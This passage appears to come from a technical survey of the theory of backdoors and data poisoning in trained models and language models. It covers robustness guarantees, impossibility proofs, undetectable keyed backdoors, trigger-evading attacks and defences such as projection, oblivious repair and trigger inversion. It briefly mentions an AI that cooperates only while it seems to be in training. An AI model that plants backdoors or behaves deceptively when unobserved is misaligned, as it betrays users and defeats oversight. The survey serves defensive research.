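Wasserstein distance depends on how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. If adding the trigger moves every prompt by a distance c, the distribution in which every prompt carries the trigger is at most c away from D, whatever p is. When p = 0, its KL divergence from D is infinite, so a KL ball of any finite radius around D excludes it, but a Wasserstein ball of radius c contains it.

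A smaller Wasserstein ball contains distributions in which the trigger has been added to only some prompts. In practice, Xu and colleagues use a version that averages squared distances, so a radius of r allows the trigger in a share (r/c)² of prompts. In the theory behind their algorithm, r is of order 1/√n. If r = 1/√n and c = 1, the share is 1/n, the equivalent of one example in the dataset. In the experiments, the parameter that serves as the radius is 0.005 or 0.01, which would allow a share of at most 0.01%.

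The following table applies the limit U/s to each guarantee, with U = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁹. None of the cited papers makes this comparison.

| Guarantee | Largest triggered share (s) | Limit on average triggered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average over D | 10⁻⁹ | 50 million |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.7% | 7.4 |
| KL ball, radius 1 | 5.9% | 0.85 |
| Total variation ball over all inputs, radius 0.1 | 10% | 0.5 |
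| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.01, c = 1 | 0.01% | 500 |

Only limits below 1 restrict the policy. The total variation ball gives the strongest limit, but its bound is correspondingly hard to prove because the ball allows 10% of the probability to move to any single input.

The Wasserstein algorithm also only approximates the worst-case loss over its ball, by penalizing how strongly the loss responds to tiny changes in each training example. A backdoor that responds only to a complete string can leave this penalty small. For text, the designer must choose how to measure distance between prompts, and that choice determines whether a prompt with the trigger counts as close to the same prompt without it.

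### Every group on a list

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, consider a list of groups that may overlap. They want a single predictor whose loss within every group of probability at least w is close to that of the best rule for that group in a chosen class. Minimizing the average loss doesn't ensure this. If one straight line separates the labels perfectly in a large group and a different line does so in a small one, a learner that minimizes only this average may choose the large group's line.

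The algorithm learns a probability for each possible label of each input. It can draw artificial labels from these probabilities, and the best prediction for such labels is known at every input. The algorithm then compares batches of real and artificial labels, using one test for each combination of a group and a competing rule. If no test finds a difference, the predictions must be nearly as good on the real labels as on the artificial ones in every group.

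The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. There are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters from an alphabet of 100, but the natural logarithm of 10²⁰ is only 46. If we ignore the enormous computation required, a laboratory could in principle make each possible trigger string its own group. But each group would be very rare, and every batch must contain more than 10/w examples, which is over ten billion for w = 10⁻⁹. The theorem also assumes that all of these examples are honest.

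*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) finds that accuracy is hard to guarantee for rare groups even with clean data. The paper studies prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. Intervals that are right for 95% of all patients could be wrong for everyone under 25. One remedy is to require 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method achieves this if it is wrong for at most 0.5% of patients overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it.

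Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, essentially no method can do this with narrower intervals when the patients' features vary continuously. For groups with probability 10⁻⁹, the overall error rate would have to be 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the intervals would usually be extremely wide. Narrower intervals are possible for a restricted list of groups, but the proof requires the number of examples to be well above the list's VC dimension divided by w. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later methods that relax the requirement or add assumptions.

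Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, do allow an adversary to corrupt the data. Their guarantee limits how far corruption can move the average prediction in each listed group. In terms of the group's own average, the limit is roughly

(corruption inside the group, as a share of all data, + slack) / (probability of the group)

This protects a group from false data about other groups. But a trigger attack puts its false data inside the triggered group, so the limit is of order ε/p. Even with no corruption in the triggered group, the guarantee is useful only if the slack is smaller than p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a slack of 10⁻¹⁰, the theorem would require more than 10¹⁹ examples.

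Hu and colleagues' algorithm looks for a group whose average prediction differs from its average label, then shifts the predictions to reduce the difference. If the triggered examples are one of the groups it checks and most of their labels are false, this shift can introduce the backdoor into the model.

The dependence on ε/p extends beyond one algorithm. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) study an adversary who can rewrite a randomly chosen share of the examples. They show that for any learner there are problems in which the adversary can cause unfairness inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarer group, even with unlimited data. The adversary can do this while leaving overall accuracy at its best possible value, so a test of average accuracy would not reveal the unfairness.

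### Two worlds with the same data

The obstacle has a short proof when a group's share of prompts, p, is smaller than the corruption fraction ε. Let T be the set of triggered prompts. Consider two worlds that produce the same prompts and pairs of answers, and that differ only in which answer is right on T. In the "English world", the English answer is right on every prompt in T, and in the "German world" the German answer is. A wrong answer has a loss of 1. Suppose for now that honest labels contain no errors.

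1. Draw N honest comparisons. About pN of them contain the trigger, and when N is large this number is almost certainly below εN.
2. In the German world, the adversary changes every triggered label to favour English. In the English world, the adversary changes nothing.
3. The learner now receives data with the same distribution in both worlds, so it cannot tell which world it is in.
4. Suppose the learned policy answers triggered prompts in English with probability r. Its average loss on T is 1 − r in the English world and r in the German world.

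One of these losses is at least 1/2, so no algorithm can guarantee a loss below 1/2 in both worlds. More data or computing power doesn't help, and neither does knowing ε or the trigger. The proof uses the same idea as the two-armed bandit example, but applies it to the loss within a group.

The adversary can make fewer changes by flipping only half of the triggered labels in either world, so that they favour each language equally often. This takes pN/2 changes, so the obstacle extends to every p below 2ε. The adversary needs even fewer changes when honest annotators disagree. If the right answer leads by two points, about 88% of honest labels favour it, and flipping 38% of the triggered labels produces an even split. The obstacle then extends to every p below about 2.6ε.

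If p = 0, the adversary doesn't need to corrupt any data. Uncorrupted data contain no triggered prompts in either world, so a learner cannot tell from them which answer is right when the trigger is present.

The proof concerns what an algorithm can guarantee, so a particular learner may still do well in the true world. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that an attacker can defeat learners that handle each subgroup using only its own data by adding fewer false examples than twice the expected size of the smallest subgroup. *Fragile Giants* (2024) proves a similar result for flipped labels.

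Such damage can be localised. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, an average of 38 false examples lowered a face classifier's accuracy by an average of 38.5 percentage points on the five worst-hit subgroups, but by only 2.9 points elsewhere. Some subgroups were hard to attack, and none dropped to zero accuracy even with twice as many false examples as members. The subgroups consisted of ordinary inputs without triggers.

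### Assuming that the trigger does not matter

A guarantee for T needs something that rules out one of the two worlds. One option is to assume trigger invariance, which means that adding the trigger never changes which answer is better. Manoj and Blum require this of their patches. Under this assumption, the German world is impossible if honest annotators prefer English answers when the prompt lacks the trigger.

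If the trigger is known, this assumption extends an average-case guarantee to triggered prompts. Suppose a filter deletes the trigger from every prompt, both in training and in use. The poisoned comparisons then become ordinary false labels, which honest labels on similar prompts can outweigh. If an attacker adds the trigger to prompts drawn from D, the policy receives the original prompts, so its average loss is the same as on ordinary traffic. A bound U on that average therefore also holds for the triggered prompts.

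The drawback is that the designer must know what to ignore. Rando and Tramèr's trigger, "SUDO", resembles a real command, and deleting "sudo" from a question about Linux may change the right answer. Similarly, a request to answer in German legitimately changes which answer is better. When each poisoned prompt has its own paraphrase as a trigger, the designer has no fixed string to delete.

This knowledge can't come from the data alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. Methods that repair a trained model also need assumptions about the form of the trigger or of the true function.

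### Trusted examples and simpler models

Trusted data can also distinguish the worlds. In the semi-verified model of *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), the learner has a small set of verified examples and a large dataset that may be mostly false. One verified comparison from T identifies the world if labels have no errors. With labels that are right 88% of the time, the majority of five verified comparisons picks the wrong world about 1.4% of the time.

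For problems with many unknowns, the learner can use the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, then use the verified examples to choose among them. This can work with far fewer verified examples than the data have dimensions (*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, 2025). How best to combine the two kinds of data is still an open question.

The verified examples must include the trigger, though. If a laboratory verifies randomly chosen prompts and p = 10⁻⁹, it will need about a billion prompts to expect one that contains the trigger. It can instead write triggered prompts and have trusted people label them, but only if it already suspects the right trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* also suggests a carefully annotated validation set, but notes that the defender would need to know which subgroups might be attacked.

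The remaining option is to restrict the class of functions so that no two differ only on T. The guarantee of Balcan and colleagues relies on this kind of restriction. Their learner can consider every rule in the class that makes at most εN errors on the training data. The true rule is among them because it makes errors only on corrupted examples. Wherever all these rules agree, their answer must be correct.

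In the earlier medical policy with a single blood-pressure threshold, suppose patients' pressures are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε = 1%. With enough data, every threshold that errs on at most 1% of the corrupted data lies within about 0.02 of the true one. The learner has to abstain for at most about 4% of patients, and a code word cannot affect its answers for the rest.

This protection disappears if the true rule is outside the class, for instance because the right treatment also depends on age. A more flexible class brings back the abstentions that Blum and Saless describe. If the class contains both the English rule and the German rule, and p is below ε, both rules can pass the error test, and the learner has to abstain on every prompt in T.

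## Finding or removing a backdoor in a trained model

When honest data contain no triggered prompts, a learner can't infer the right answers to them. After training, however, the laboratory also has the model, and could in principle discover how it responds to a trigger by testing it or reading its weights. The laboratory might also disable a backdoor without finding it.

### What an attacker who runs the training can hide

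*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

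Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier, and without the key no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

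Reading the weights does not always reveal a backdoor either. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from one trained without a backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data. Both kinds have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption shared by some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network.

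This attacker has more power than one who rewrites a fraction ε of the data. In the first result, the company can build any classifier it likes. In the second, it runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers for the hidden layer. A dishonest annotator can do neither, so the theorems do not show that poisoned preference data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually be detectable, because existing statistical tests find its traces. The results matter most to a laboratory that builds on someone else's model.

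Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent doesn't change it, whatever the training objective. It is an open question whether backdoors that can't be detected by inspecting the weights can also survive further training.

One remedy is to add random noise to each input and average the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the trigger's effect on the input, an input and its triggered copy get nearly the same output. This replaces the missing data with an assumed limit on the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model's answers on ordinary inputs worse. The attacker can also make the model wrong on the target input and everything near it, so the averaged answers agree but are wrong.

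### Deleting directions that ordinary states never use

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a user who has downloaded a policy and can't afford to retrain it. For a self-driving car, the trigger could be a sticker in the camera's view. The user can, however, test the car for a few days on a closed track where nobody can put up stickers. The defence has three steps:

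1. Run the policy in the clean environment and record the states it observes.
2. Find the directions in which these states vary most. Together they span the "safe subspace".
3. In normal use, project every observed state onto the safe subspace and give the policy the projection instead of the state.

The central assumption is that the trigger adds only a component perpendicular to the safe subspace. The projection then removes it completely, so the policy acts as if the trigger were absent. In the earlier spam filter example, ordinary emails never contain invisible characters, so the projection sets the third count to zero. The patched spam (1, 4, 1) becomes (1, 4, 0), its score falls from 7 to −3, and the filter rejects it.

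The theorem compares the best possible value in the clean environment with the value of the repaired policy while the attacker is using the trigger. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss with the trigger present ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(variance in the deleted directions) + sampling error

Here L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the state changes, and γ is the discount factor, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n for n clean states if the triggered states have bounded average length. The bound does not depend on the trigger probability p, so it is just as strong for a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use.

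The first term does not shrink with more data. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. With L = 1, the bound is informative only if the square root is below 0.01, so the deleted directions must account for almost none of the ordinary variation.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, with triggers that fit this assumption. In Boxing, the state consists of 32 bytes of the game's memory, one of which is always zero in normal play. Setting that byte to 255 made the agent walk up to its opponent and get hit without fighting back. In Breakout, a 6 × 6 pixel square in a corner of the screen made the agent stop moving its paddle. The repaired policies recovered their clean performance in both games while the trigger was present. The repair needed at most 24 clean states in Boxing, but tens of thousands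 in Breakout, where a state has 28,224 pixel values.

The user must also choose how many directions to keep. The best number was about 24 of 32 in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout, and performance fell with more or fewer. Keeping too few deletes information the policy needs, and keeping too many can let the trigger through.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same projection to programs that control mobile phone networks, again assuming that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. It reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states. But an attacker can avoid the defence by building a trigger from features of ordinary states, such as an unusual combination of familiar objects, because the projection doesn't remove them. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) examines the network's activations instead of the observed states. *PolicyGuard*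 and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defend an agent while it is running, which works only if a monitor can measure some difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour.

### Computing the answer from other inputs

A laboratory can sometimes avoid running the model on the suspicious input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

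The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (it keeps only the remainder after division by n) and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if the program gets x + y itself wrong.

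For machine learning, the simplest case is a true function that is nearly linear, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To get the value at an input x*, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its values at these two inputs and extend the straight line through those values to x*.
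3. Repeat this many times and take the median.

Suppose the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, including x*. Each line then has at most a 2% chance of using a bad value. With 21 independent lines, the median can be badly wrong only if at least 11 of them use a bad value, which has a probability below one in a trillion. The attacker may choose x* and design the model in any way that keeps it accurate on most inputs.

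An average-case guarantee is useful here because the method requires the model to have good average accuracy, which the laboratory can check with a modest number of clean examples. The method has no data on triggered inputs, so it relies on an assumption about the true function that makes the right answer at x* follow from the right answers elsewhere.

The method magnifies small errors, however. With d features, the error bound at x* is 20d times the error allowed on most inputs. For 100 features, an error of 0.00005 can become 0.1. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth when the true labels have harmless random noise. They also extend the method to polynomials, where the magnification is much worse. Ignoring constants, it is about 700 million for a degree-three polynomial in 100 features.

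Local repair returns a clean answer for one input and has to run again for the next, while global repair returns a complete clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve global repair when inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries. They assume that the true function is close to one whose nonzero weights are all large, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few entries.

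The algorithm queries the suspicious model to find which products have large weights. A backdoor that affects a tiny share of inputs can barely change any weight, so it can't hide a product with a large weight. The algorithm then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples. Local repair of a linear function needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features. Learning the function from scratch would take more examples as the number of features grows.

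Goldwasser and colleagues show that no secure repair can work for every distribution, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could help real systems. The linear method also requires x* to lie in the region of ordinary inputs, so it doesn't cover the spam filter's invisible characters, although the projection of Bharti and colleagues does. A prompt containing a string that nobody ordinarily types is more like the spam filter case, and the right answer to a prompt is unlikely to be a nearly linear function of its characters.

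### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano and colleagues study a four-step game in which a defender must recognise a random trigger. Let ρ be the largest share of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the original.

1. The attacker chooses the input distribution D and an original function from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on at most a share ρ of inputs overall.
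4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − cρV, where c is a constant and V is the class's VC dimension. Detection is therefore reliable when ρ is much smaller than 1/V. A trigger's rarity helps the defender in this game, although it also makes a bound on the average useless against the trigger.

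The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws a set of about 1/(5ρ) ordinary inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. Each set has at most about a 20% chance of including an input on which the two functions differ. The defender repeats this with new sets and flags the suspicious input if most predictions differ from the function's output on it. With V = 1,000 and ρ = 10⁻⁹, the proof gives an error of about 0.0015%. With V equal to a billion, as it could be for a large network, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

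The exact strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But for general logical circuits of limited size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same way.

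Some classes of model have a much faster defence. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf's depth is the number of questions it takes to reach it. If inputs are evenly distributed, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose a clean tree and a backdoored tree, each with 1,000 leaves, disagree on the trigger but on at most one input in a billion overall. The depths of the two leaves the trigger reaches must then add up to at least 30, because shallower leaves would make the trees disagree more often. In either tree, at most about 3% of ordinary inputs reach a leaf at depth 15 or more. About 97% of random triggers therefore reach a shallower leaf in the clean tree, so their leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 15. A defender who flags every leaf at depth 15 or more catches these triggers and raises few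 false alarms.

This defence inspects how the function computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar methods for other models. They also give an example, due to Thomas Read, where a simple version fails. In a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, every possible pattern of signals at each gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that looks for unusual patterns at individual gates would therefore not flag the trigger.

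All these results make up for the missing data by assuming that the trigger is random and the function class is known. The first assumption fails for poisoned preference data, where the attacker chooses the trigger. A model relearned from ordinary prompts might still ignore a string that never appears in them, but the theorem doesn't limit its errors on prompts with that string. The first assumption also fails for the case that interests Christiano and colleagues most, an AI system that learns on its own to cooperate only while it seems to be in training. They consider relearning an unsatisfying defence against this because a similar learning process produced the behaviour.

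### Estimating rare outputs and searching for triggers

If ordinary tests would almost never include the trigger, a laboratory can try to estimate how often a model misbehaves without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to do this for small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws them more often than usual, and corrects for this by giving each a smaller weight. If a trigger normally appears with probability 10⁻⁹ but is in half the sampled prompts, each prompt containing it gets a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores that the model computes for possible outputs, then extends it to outputs too rare to observe.

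Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling. Against a backdoor, importance sampling works only if the search finds triggered prompts or something close to them. Extrapolation can work without finding them, but only if the scores on ordinary prompts indicate how the model behaves on triggered ones. That may not hold if the backdoor operates separately from the rest of the model.

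Even an exact estimate of how often a model gives a certain harmful answer can fail to reveal a backdoor. If the model gives that answer to one ordinary prompt in a million without the trigger, a trigger that appears with probability p = 10⁻⁹ raises the frequency by only 0.1%, and one with p = 0 doesn't change it. The laboratory can test on a different distribution, such as ordinary prompts followed by ten random characters. With 100 possible characters, each ten-character trigger then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. To rule out all of them, the laboratory would have to show that the harmful answer is rarer than that, and it would need to know which answers to look for.

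Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will require new estimation methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that samples the network's internal activations instead of texts, and describes it as diagnostic rather than defensive. The paper notes that a related method, which does have guarantees, applies to networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

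The TrojAI programme, whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, began in 2020 and tested practical detectors over several years. It focused on models that had finished training, since buyers often can't inspect the training data. Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches its teams developed, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set of other models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. The method relies on a new backdoor leaving traces similar to those in the reference set.

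Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It takes much more computation, and it assumes that the trigger belongs to a set of patterns small enough to search. That assumption is hard to meet for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that such possibilities make traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

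Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these as well.

A laboratory that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The repairs the programme tested reduced the threat, but according to Reese and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. A defender therefore can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.
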